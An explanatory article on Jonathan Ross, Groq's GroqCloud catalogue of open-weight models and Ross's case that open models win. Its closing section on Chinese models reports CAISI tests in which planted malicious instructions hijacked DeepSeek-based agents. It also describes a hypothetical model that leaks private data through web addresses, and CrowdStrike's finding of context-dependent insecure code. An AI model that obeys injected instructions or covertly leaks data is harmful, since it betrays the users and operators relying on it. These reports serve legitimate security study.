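# Jonathan Ross on open-weight models: Llama, GroqCloud and China

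## Ross, Groq and the models it served

Jonathan Ross is an engineer who started the project that became Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for AI work. He founded the chip company Groq in 2016 and ran it until December 2025, when Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, hired him. Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. As Groq's chief executive, Ross argued that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, beat closed ones. Groq sold fast access to open-weight models, at first mostly Meta's Llama and later models from China and from OpenAI.

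The TPU began as a side project, Ross says in Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*. Google used the chip for about a year before announcing it. Other companies then called, and one proposed that Ross build a second such chip so that AI would not be concentrated in one place. He thought going from one owner to two was a small improvement; he wanted everyone to have access. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, did poorly in a test game before its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol. Ross's team spent 30 days moving the program to the TPU, and the same model played far better on the faster hardware. He concluded that computing speed affects the quality of an answer as well as the wait for it.

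### What it takes to serve a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if its training data and code stay private. Ross usually calls such models "open source", though strictly that term requires more than published weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a licensed partner. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Serving means running a model on one's own machines and selling or giving others access.

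Groq serves models to developers through GroqCloud, an online service. A developer's program sends GroqCloud a request containing a secret key that identifies the account, the name of a model, and the text to answer. A sample request in Groq's *Changelog* uses Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to answer why fast inference is critical for reasoning models. GroqCloud checks the key and the account's limits, then passes the text to machines that already hold Kimi K2's weights. Software splits the text into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. The model uses all of them to compute one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a natural end or a length limit. The developer can receive the tokens one by one as they appear or all together at the end.

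Groq charges for both input and output tokens. Its *Supported Models* lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, with a speed of about 500 tokens a second. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would take roughly a second to generate and cost $0.00045, or about 2,200 answers per dollar. Developers can switch models by editing one field. GroqCloud also copies the message format of OpenAI's service, and Groq (2025) advertised that switching from OpenAI took three lines of code.

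The slow part of running a model is generating tokens one at a time, because the processor has to read the weights again for each new token. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual AI chip, keeps most of the weights in separate memory outside the processor. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, memory that delivers 3 terabytes a second takes about 23 milliseconds to transfer them, so a single user gets at most about 43 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators can raise that limit by splitting the model across several GPUs, but they are still limited by the traffic between memory and processor.

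Groq's chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), uses no external memory. Groq spreads a model's weights over many chips, each of which does a small part of the computation and passes its result to the next. Ross compares the arrangement to an assembly line. Data travels a short distance, which saves time and energy. Ross told *Pioneers of AI* that GPUs use more energy on memory reads alone than Groq's chips use in total, though that is a vendor's comparison. The drawback is that a large model ties up many chips even when few people are using it. This caused Groq difficulty at least once. According to its *Changelog*, the company released Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, on 23 July 2024 and took it offline on 8 August "due to overwhelming demand".

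### From the Llama demonstration to gpt-oss

Groq announced in a post on 7 November 2023 that it had run Llama 2 70B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, at 300 tokens a second. Ross recalls potential customers asking why anyone would need a model to write faster than a person can read. He pointed out that nobody wants web pages to load at reading speed, but this did not persuade them.

A demonstration on Groq's website, which spread widely in February 2024, changed their minds. GroqCloud opened as a private beta on 7 February with Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral. The newsletter article *Groq elevates AI processing speeds with advanced chips* reported speeds of 300 tokens a second for Llama and 480 for Mixtral, and described selling chips as the company's main business. That soon changed. "All of a sudden we went viral", Ross said on *Pioneers of AI*,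 and Groq hurried to let developers build on the service. He had planned to sell hardware and use the proceeds to pay for a cloud. He came to believe from experience that customers with a working system see a new kind of chip as a problem, because somebody has to get the software running on it.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Groq had it running by 19 April. Groq said the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured 877 tokens a second on the 8-billion-parameter version and 284 on the 70-billion one, more than twice the speed of any other provider. A month later, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *5 posts tagged “groq”* that the text was arriving fast enough to make web browsers stutter while formatting it.

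Groq then added two models from outside Meta. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, released on GroqCloud on 26 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It had further trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on samples from its own, much larger R1. Groq called DeepSeek's openness "a game-changer" in its launch post. Ross said on *Pioneers of AI* that DeepSeek had ended any doubt that rival models were now interchangeable, a claim central to his case for open models.

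Mistral Saba followed on 25 February 2025. Groq ran the 24-billion-parameter model at 330 tokens a second from Saudi Arabia, partly to meet demand for regional languages. Groq had installed nearly 20,000 chips in the country, and Ross said they were serving traffic 51 days after the contract was signed. His remarks were about the data centre, not Saba. Saba is weaker evidence of Groq's reliance on open models than the rest of the catalogue, because it is unclear whether Mistral ever published its weights.

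On 5 April 2025, the day Meta released Llama 4, Groq (2025) put both versions online. Scout, the smaller, ran at over 460 tokens a second and cost $0.11 per million input tokens and $0.34 per million output tokens. Maverick, the larger, cost $0.50 and $0.77 respectively. Ross commented, "We built Groq to drive the cost of compute to zero". Nine days later Groq reported measurements by Artificial Analysis of 607 tokens a second for Scout and 297 for Maverick. Both models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, which reduces computation, but the machines must still hold all 400 billion.

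On 29 April 2025, Groq partnered with Meta to run Llama 4 on its chips for Meta's new official Llama API, at up to 625 tokens a second. The API would let developers use Llama models without hosting them. Until then, Groq had obtained Llama weights much as anyone else could. Ross said the arrangement "raises the bar for model performance" and spoke of speed, consistency and cost. At first, the service was only a preview for selected developers, with a wider release promised in the following weeks.

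Groq added Kimi K2 to GroqCloud on 15 July 2025. The model has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for any one token, and was by far the largest in this sequence. Groq quoted over 200 tokens a second for the updated version of 5 September, and Willison got 445 the next day when he asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Groq's changelog entries for the two releases include no comment from Ross.

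OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and Groq had both running the same day, the larger at over 500 tokens a second and the smaller at over 1,000. In a launch statement carried by Arabian Business, Ross said OpenAI was "setting a new high-performance standard in open source models" and that Groq was built to run models like these. His launch-day statements are press-release lines that show little beyond what Groq was selling, and the arguments worth testing come from his long interviews.

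### A business that needed other firms' weights

Groq never had its own frontier model, one that competes with the most capable in the world. The closest it came was two Llama 3 models, which it trained further in July 2024 to use software tools and withdrew in January 2025. Its later product Compound, which answers questions by searching the web and running code, combined gpt-oss-120b with Llama models. Other companies had done the expensive initial training of all these models and released them free of charge.

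Ross built Groq expecting people to keep giving away their models. Looking back on the company's founding, he told *Pioneers of AI* that "people are giving away the models for free", along with the software for building them, such as Google's TensorFlow. He doubted that software would protect a company from competitors, so he chose hardware, even though it was difficult.

He also described how customers came to Groq. Developers often build a product on the most capable model they can get, then try to launch it and find that running it for real users costs too much. "So then they look for open source models, smaller models", he said, and try to move the application to one of those. Groq could serve them at that stage, but it could not have served the product on a closed model without a licence from the model's developer.

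Ross therefore had a commercial interest in good open-weight models. Each release gave Groq something new to sell without paying for the research, and Ross said that "Every time a new model's released, our usage spikes". If buyers came to see models as interchangeable, they would choose among suppliers by speed and price, the two things Groq advertised. If closed models stayed clearly better, Groq would be left with the customers who could make do with weaker ones. Even his advice on Nvidia's GPUs, which seems to go against his interest, is consistent with it. When customers asked whether to stop buying the GPUs, he told them to get every one they could, reasoning that more training produces better models and better models lead to more inference.

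This is a reason to check his arguments, and in particular where his evidence comes from. His account of customers giving up expensive models draws on the people who came to Groq. A company that tried a closed model, found the price acceptable and kept using it had no reason to call him. The switch he describes may well be common, but his account is not enough to establish how common it is.

Ross's commercial interest in open models is no reason to dismiss what he says about them. Somebody who runs open models all day learns things about their cost and quality that outsiders do not, and whether open models win does not depend on who profits. If Ross's memory of 2016 is right, he also believed that models would be free before he had a company that needed them to be, although he was telling the story in 2025, when the bet looked good. Anything he has said since December 2025 comes from a different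 commercial position, because Nvidia sells chips to the developers of closed models as well as open ones.

### Groq and Llama in late 2026

Ross left Groq in a deal that gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence for Groq's chip technology. Dina (2026), in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*, puts the deal's reported value at around $20 billion and adds that Nvidia also hired Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other engineers. When el Kaliouby asked Ross earlier in 2025 what would stop Nvidia from designing a chip for inference, he cited Groq's early start and its software, which he said let Groq adapt faster than almost anyone. Nvidia licensed Groq's design instead, and in March 2026 it presented the Groq 3 LPX, a system built on the technology. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, reported the start of volume manufacture in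 August.

Groq continued as a separate company under a new chief executive, Adam Winter. On 22 June 2026 Groq (2026) announced $650 million in new capital to expand as an inference cloud, in a round led by the investment firms Disruptive and Infinitum. It reported 13 data centres and more than five million developers, up from 1.4 million at the time of the Llama API announcement, and aimed to approach 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027. Part of the money pays to equip those data centres with Nvidia's LPX systems, which contain technology that Groq invented. ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* ("The circle has closed", 2026) reported that Groq joined Nvidia's programme for cloud partners in August.

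PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026) describes another round led by Disruptive in the same month, with Nvidia planning to take part. Seyfferth's *Groq will seine Bewertung auf 8 Mrd. Dollar mehr als verdoppeln* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by November Groq was seeking a valuation of $8 billion, more than double August's. That puts the August figure below $4 billion, compared with the $6.9 billion that Groq (2025) had announced three months before the Nvidia deal. Investors evidently thought the company was worth much less without Ross, his engineers and sole control of the chip, but then began to value it more highly.

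The catalogue has changed as much as the company. Groq retires models quickly, and the shutdown notices in Groq's *Model Deprecation* show where it has been sending customers:

| Model | Developer | Added to GroqCloud | Withdrawn | Replacement Groq suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | 7 Feb 2024 | 20 Mar 2025 | Mistral Saba or Llama 3.3 70B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 6 Dec 2024 | 16 Aug 2026* | gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.6 27B |
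| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | DeepSeek | 26 Jan 2025 | 2 Oct 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B or gpt-oss-120b |
| Mistral Saba | Mistral | 25 Feb 2025 | 30 Jul 2025 | Qwen3 32B |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5 Apr 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 5 Apr 2025 | 17 Jul 2026* | gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.6 27B |
| Kimi K2 0905 | Moonshot AI | 5 Sep 2025 | 15 Apr 2026 | gpt-oss-120b |

*Free and developer plans only; customers with committed-spend contracts kept access.

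By late August 2026 Groq, which had made its name on Llama, was steering ordinary users to OpenAI's models. The general-purpose text models open to any developer on GroqCloud were OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and, as a preview, Qwen3.6 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Groq still offered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7, from another Chinese developer, but only to enterprise customers through its sales staff. The only other Meta models were two tiny ones that screen incoming text for attempts to manipulate a chatbot.

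Meta has stopped adding to the Llama line. In August 2026 the newest Llama on its developer site was still Llama 4, from April 2025. In April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark, its first model in a year according to *Life After Llama*, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised that open models would follow.

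Meta did release open-weight models under the new name, Muse. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported the release of Muse Glimmer in August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 30 billion weights and is small enough to run on a home computer. Meta released the weights of a far larger model on 15 October, with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time. The analyst Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was then the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Meta's own licence for it limits commercial use, though Meta says many developers can use the model for free.

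It is hard to tell whether this brings Meta back to the centre of Groq's catalogue. Meta's announcement lists Groq among the services offering Muse Spark Open from the first day, but omits it from a second list of hosting partners further down.

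## Why Ross says open models win

In the *Pioneers of AI* episode that Masters of Scale released on 9 April 2025, Rana el Kaliouby asked Ross whether it was important for models to be open. He instead asked whether a closed model can compete once there are many open ones, and answered that "open always wins, always". He had already explained much of his reasoning in *Jonathan Ross* (2025), an episode of the venture-capital podcast 20VC published on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1.

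Ross starts with Linux, the free operating system, which won even though people thought it was buggier and less secure than its commercial rivals. He therefore gives little weight to doubts about the quality of open models. He adds that customers can swap one model for another at no cost, and he takes R1 as proof that models have become commodities, products so alike that buyers choose by price, speed or brand. A developer then gains little by keeping its weights secret, and it gives up the users, goodwill and outside help that openness brings. Ross concludes that a closed developer should release its weights and compete on brand and distribution.

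### The Linux analogy

"Always" is too strong even for Linux. Activant Capital's *The Future of Open Source AI* (2025) gives Linux 4% of personal computers and Windows 70%. Linux did win on servers, and Android phones run on a version of it. Activant, an investment firm, concludes from several such markets that open technology does well where buyers care about cost, control and customisation, while closed technology does well where they care about ease of use and product quality. If that holds for AI, open models should do best in the automated work companies run in bulk, and closed models in the chatbots and coding tools people use directly.

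Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, makes a narrower version of Ross's claim in *We Have No Moat*: "Open wins in technologies that drive a shared benefit. Always." Rival companies can share the cost of a server operating system because none of them sells it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models. Ma (2026) suggests in *The war between competing AI models* that open and closed models could coexist as Android and Apple do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Ross's present employer, Nvidia, takes a similar view: "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open" (quoted in NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*).

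Ross pointed out that Linux has switching costs and models do not. If Linux won even though it was hard to switch to, open models should win faster, which could help his case. But switching costs also protect a winner. Once companies had built their software and trained their staff around Linux, they had good reason to stay. Without switching costs, customers can leave an open model as easily as a closed one. Groq itself moved from Llama to gpt-oss.

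### Are models interchangeable?

Individuals do switch easily. Fortune (2026) reported that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many of his daily tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its launch in July 2026. He had been using another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Ross described the same habit among Groq's engineers in 20VC's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025). They went from Sourcegraph's coding tool to Anthropic's and then to OpenAI's Codex, and he expected them back at Sourcegraph the next month. The engineers' switching is good evidence against lock-in but weak evidence that open models win, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools were built on closed models.

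Companies have more to move when they switch models. Ross's own customers had to test whether they could "port their application" to a cheaper model. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the typical large company as having signed one contract for a frontier model in 2024 and sent everything through it ever since. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that when Thomson Reuters decided to take document review off Anthropic's Claude, it built its own model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A panellist in a transcript published by apenwarr (2026) argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each building an integrated system, much like the iPhone, to lock customers in. Ross is close to right about a bare model that a program calls through a standard interface, but less so about everything a company builds around it.

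Ross's claim about commodities was bolder. By April 2025, he said, nobody serious was still thinking of building a company "purely based on the quality of the model". The cheaper end of the market has since come to look much as he described. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis measurements that put DeepSeek's V4 Flash one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a capability index. OpenAI had cut its price by 80%, but DeepSeek's model still cost 60% less per task. At the higher end of the market, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote on rival answers.

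But buyers still pay a large premium for some models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account and switch between them by changing one line of code. According to Fortune's commentary, Anthropic accounts for about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. The other 88% of tokens make up the other half, so the average Anthropic token sold for about seven times as much as the average token from everyone else. Some of that gap may come from a different mix of input and output tokens, which are priced differently. Even so, buyers who can switch that easily wouldn't pay anything close to seven times as much for a commodity.

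Businesses will pay only a limited premium for the most advanced models. Anthropic's Fable 5, widely considered the most advanced model on sale in August 2026, cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Nolan reports that these figures come from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. According to the same report, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told readers that Fable 5 had reached the market's ceiling.

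Ross's more recent account is more careful. In a conversation at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, transcribed as *Jonathan Ross on AI Chips* (2026), he described an experiment at Groq in which models tried to prove that parts of a circuit were correct. Anthropic's Opus needed the fewest attempts but cost the most. Alibaba's Qwen 32B, which he called "a good model, not a great model", needed more attempts but solved every problem faster and more cheaply. This works because an automatic check catches each wrong answer, so a fast model can try again. He added that a more capable model that was also fast would be "even better". On this account, models differ in quality, but speed can make up the difference on work that a machine can check. That is easier to defend than the claim that all models are the same, though the evidence comes from Groq's test of its own chips.

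### What outsiders can improve

Ross also expects developers who release their models openly to get help from outsiders. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can fix the code and send the fix to the maintainers, who check it and add it to the version they release to everyone. Model weights have no lines of code to correct. Outsiders can train a copy further, compress it or write faster software to run it, but further training produces a separate model, and the original developer has no dependable way to combine many such models into one. Without the training data, outsiders can't rebuild the original either.

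The separate models can be very good. Harvey, a legal technology company, trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further to make Harvey Tenet. Nolan reports that, according to Harvey, Tenet beat K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey benefited first from the improvement, and Moonshot only indirectly. Meta had a similar experience with DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama.

Developers do gain knowledge in return. Shao and Graylin argue that Chinese companies released their weights partly to draw on researchers around the world, and that foreign cloud companies then bore much of the cost of running the models. Having others cover that cost has little to do with Linux. Moonshot can reach American users without building an American data centre, but it doesn't automatically get a share of what the hosts earn. By August 2026 it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their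 revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises.

### Meta and OpenAI

Ross said Meta could give Llama away because of its network effects, meaning that its services become more useful to each person as others join. A rival that downloads Llama gets the model but not the people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so Meta keeps what makes it money. Ross knew the company well. Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg had praised Groq in public and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was Groq's technical adviser.

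Meta still had those network effects in April 2026, when it kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself. They explain why Meta can release a model without undermining its business, but not when it will choose to. Its open releases in August and October fit Ross's account better, although the limits on commercial use of Muse Spark Open suggest that Meta thinks those weights are worth something. The reasoning also doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to the models they would be giving away.

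OpenAI did half of what Ross advised, releasing the two gpt-oss models about six months after the 20VC interview, but it has kept its leading models closed. Nothing suggests that his advice prompted the release. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) attributes it to competition from China. The article also quotes Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that a developer in the lead has an "incredibly valuable asset" and little reason to give it to competitors when it can sell access at a premium.

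Toner and Ross disagree more about the facts than about incentives. Ross's advice was sound if OpenAI's best model was no better than what anyone could download, because keeping it closed then protected nothing. If the model was better, OpenAI would have given up the premium it could charge by releasing it. OpenAI behaved as though it was better, and customers kept paying. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* reported that OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, along with Meta, Google and Nvidia. Signing the letter did not commit OpenAI to releasing its best models.

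### Who is winning, by each measure

Several sources measure how open and closed models are doing, each in a different way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports OpenRouter's ranking of models by tokens. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares benchmark scores. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Nolan reports Ramp's figures on what businesses buy. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) adds up the revenue of the two largest closed developers.

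| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Tokens per week on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models held the top five places |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, 3 December 2026 | The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones; the best American one was about six |
| Menlo Ventures | Share of companies' AI workloads, mid-2025 | 13% ran on open models, down from 19% six months earlier |
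| Nolan | Ramp's figures on businesses that buy AI, July 2026 | 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January; Anthropic had 43.5% and OpenAI 39.7% |
| Todd | Annualised revenue, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion |

The OpenRouter ranking is the most striking result in Ross's favour, and Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026) found Chinese models in the top five again in early August. But the ranking is narrow evidence, because OpenRouter carries only 1–2% of the world's tokens and leans towards open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). The three-month gap Raschka reports is better evidence for Ross, because it compares the models directly. A buyer who can wait three months gets roughly the same benchmark scores for much less money, though benchmarks are a poor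 guide to what a company will trust a model to do.

In Ramp's figures, the number of buyers using platforms that serve open models grew by about a third in six months. Ramp counts buyers regardless of how much they spend, and leaves out companies that download weights and run them on their own machines. Kharazian saw no sign that this growth had yet cut spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and new buyers were still choosing the established American developers.

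Revenue is the least favorable measure for open models, since anyone who runs one at home pays its developer nothing. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report cited by Nolan, or about $120 million a year at that pace. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning around 800 times as much. Other companies also make money serving DeepSeek's models, but they would have to make hundreds of times what DeepSeek does to close the gap.

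Open models could handle most queries while closed models earn most of the revenue. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Krikorian said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If the price difference were 50-fold and all queries were the same length, the closed developers' 5% would bring in about 72% of the revenue. Ross never defined winning, so it is unclear whether he would count this as a win for open models.

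### "Highly undervalued"

Ross has also been optimistic about the closed developers. In the 20VC episode of 29 September 2025, asked to choose between investing in OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $180 billion, he said he wanted both and called them "highly undervalued". In April he had said that a closed model "was never really a moat to begin with".

Scarce compute explains part of this. Both companies were limiting how much their customers could use, and Ross thought either could nearly double its revenue within a month with twice the inference capacity. Competition makes a commodity cheap only when sellers can supply more of it, so even identical products fetch a good price when every seller has sold out. But a shortage helps everyone who sells compute, including companies that serve open models, so it can't explain why buyers on OpenRouter pay so much more for Anthropic's tokens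 than for others.

Brand may explain some of the rest. Ross had advised closed developers to compete on brand, so he evidently thought a company with a commodity model could still be worth something. New buyers' preference for the established developers fits this, although they may just think the models are better. The two views can therefore both be true if "open always wins" means only that open models will be good and widely used. The case for OpenAI to give away its best weights is still weak. Release would do the company little harm if Ross is right about brand, but it already sells everything it can produce, so it has little reason to risk the great harm that would follow if he is wrong.

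### The argument from access

Ross also wants open models because he thinks access to AI should be shared, whether or not open models win commercially. On *Pioneers of AI* he said that a worry about concentration led him to found Groq. One person might be able to call on a thousand PhD students to solve a problem while a competitor could not. He wanted "equivalent access" for everyone, "not just the wealthiest in society".

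Open weights do remove one barrier, because it is harder to raise the price of a model or cut off access to it once people have downloaded it. The owner of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, and a government can order the owner to turn customers away. Nolan notes that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds.

Open models still need expensive compute. Ross told el Kaliouby that people are left out because compute is too expensive or they can't get enough of it, and that some who had paid for GPUs waited as long as a year. Kimi K2's trillion weights, at one byte each, take up a terabyte of memory, so it takes 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece just to hold them. Shao and Graylin point out that most users don't want to run their own machines, because they would also have to handle security, monitoring and maintenance. Groq gave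 away small amounts of compute and charged for business use. Ross compared this to how a hotel treats electricity. It lets a guest charge a phone for free but would bill anyone running a data centre.

At GTC in March 2026, Ross said that Groq had very fast AI but lacked the throughput to deliver it, and that it "couldn't run anything large". That is odd, since Groq had served Kimi K2, unless he meant at high volume. He also said the world still lacked inference compute and the energy to power it. When asked how he would use Nvidia's new system in his listeners' place, he recommended giving speed to premium customers. He also thought companies should give their best engineers the fastest tokens. This is sensible advice for rationing scarce machines, but it would leave access far from equivalent.

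Open weights may also move the concentration from models to chips. Bill Wong, a researcher at Info-Tech Research Group, told The Daily Upside that Nvidia's support for free models leaves its business customers with more money for hardware. Much of that hardware comes from Nvidia, so people who own a copy of the weights may still depend on one company for the chips to run them.

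## Chinese models on American servers

On *Pioneers of AI*, Rana el Kaliouby told Ross that she didn't know whether she could trust a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, or where her data was going. Ross replied that there were two different things to worry about.

Ross's first concern was user data. In the Masters of Scale transcript, he says a company in China has no way to refuse the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), so people should assume that a query to DeepSeek's own service "might as well be" going straight to the party with their name on it. His second concern was the models' answers. Chinese models had learned to give the party's line on Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, and Ross thought deliberate bias would be worse than this censorship. He imagined the party wanting a certain candidate to win an election, and the model recommending that candidate to everyone who asked.

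Ross recommended assuming, as a precaution, that Chinese officials read DeepSeek's traffic, though he offered no evidence that they do. The assumption is sensible for anything confidential, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

### What changes when the weights move

A person who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to computers that DeepSeek controls. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the model needs the unencrypted text, so DeepSeek has the question, the answer and the account they belong to.

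When an American company runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, users' questions go to that company. The weights can't open a network connection by themselves, and DeepSeek receives nothing.

When a customer uses a closed model through another firm, the requests may still go to the model's developer. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, describes itself as a "pass-through" for batches of requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and those developers' storage policies apply. A host running downloaded weights has no reason to send the developer anything.

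Moving the weights to American servers does much less about bias, because the weights stay the same. It removes only the censorship that DeepSeek applies outside the model. In early 2025, users saw DeepSeek's app start to answer questions on forbidden subjects and then delete the answers, because a separate filter removed them. Without that filter, the model may finish its answer, but the answer will still reflect its training.

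The two worries are harder to separate once a model can act. Many companies now let models search the web, run code and send email. The weights still can't open a connection, but the software around them will open one when the model's output calls for it. In principle, a model with a hidden tendency to leak data could put private text into a web address and have the software fetch it. Putting the server in America isn't enough to stop this, but a host can guard against it by limiting which sites the software may contact.

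### Groq's promise and Sacks's endorsement

Ross said that Groq deletes all queries after they are done and does not retain users' data. Groq also says on its community help page that it discards prompts after generating a response.

The contract was a little weaker than Ross's promise that queries are deleted as soon as they are done. Under Groq's *Terms of Use* (2024), which were still in force when Ross spoke, the company could keep and use prompts and answers only to perform the service, and it promised not to "permanently retain" them. Those terms rule out building an archive or training on customers' questions, but they set no deadline for deletion.

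In *Data Privacy*, a thread on Groq's forum, a user complained that the privacy policy didn't cover prompts and that the assurances in a forum post and an employee's video interview "aren't legally binding". Groq's staff promised clearer documents. Groq's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from November of that year, still excludes customers' prompts and refers readers to a separate services agreement. It does cover the metadata Groq collects, such as request times and file sizes.

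An American host may also use servers outside America. Groq's privacy policy mentions processing operations in several countries, and Ross told el Kaliouby that the chips in Saudi Arabia were serving traffic from around the world. None of this sends a query to China, so Groq did address the worry Ross described. A customer who needs data to stay in the United States would want a written guarantee that it will.

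Ross also said that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had recommended using American companies that ran DeepSeek's model and had named Groq as one of them. In a Fox News interview in January 2025, quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks warned users of DeepSeek's app that "your data will go back to China". He named no American host in the quoted remarks, so the claim that he endorsed Groq depends on Ross's account. *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it's been 'crushed with demand' for China's DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Cerebras, a competing American chip company, was also offering DeepSeek from servers in the United States in January 2025.

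### Evidence of bias in the weights

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, is the broadest study of slanted answers. The China Media Project produced it with money from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Colville, Yang and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from what the Chinese Communist Party calls public opinion guidance, which selects and shapes the information people receive. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen is censoring, but users may not notice guidance, such as fluent answers about religion or China's reputation abroad that give only the government's point of view.

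The researchers asked models from ten companies questions in several languages. Some were original Chinese models, and others were models that developers had built on top of them. None was completely free of guidance, and developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. The study is qualitative and does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter guidance.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny. The ratio also depends on how rarely the American models repeated such narratives.

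CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to the Kimi K2 that Groq served, found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English. However, English speakers are not necessarily safe. Colville and colleagues report that some of Alibaba's Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they did not give in other languages.

CAISI also tested AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. The testers planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American frontier models. The Chinese government may not have intended this, since careless safety training would have the same effect. Either way, the weakness remains when a company runs the model in America.

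In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek's R1, which its researchers ran from the raw weights with no app or filter around it. With neutral requests, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, although the location has no bearing on how to write safe code. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. It suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

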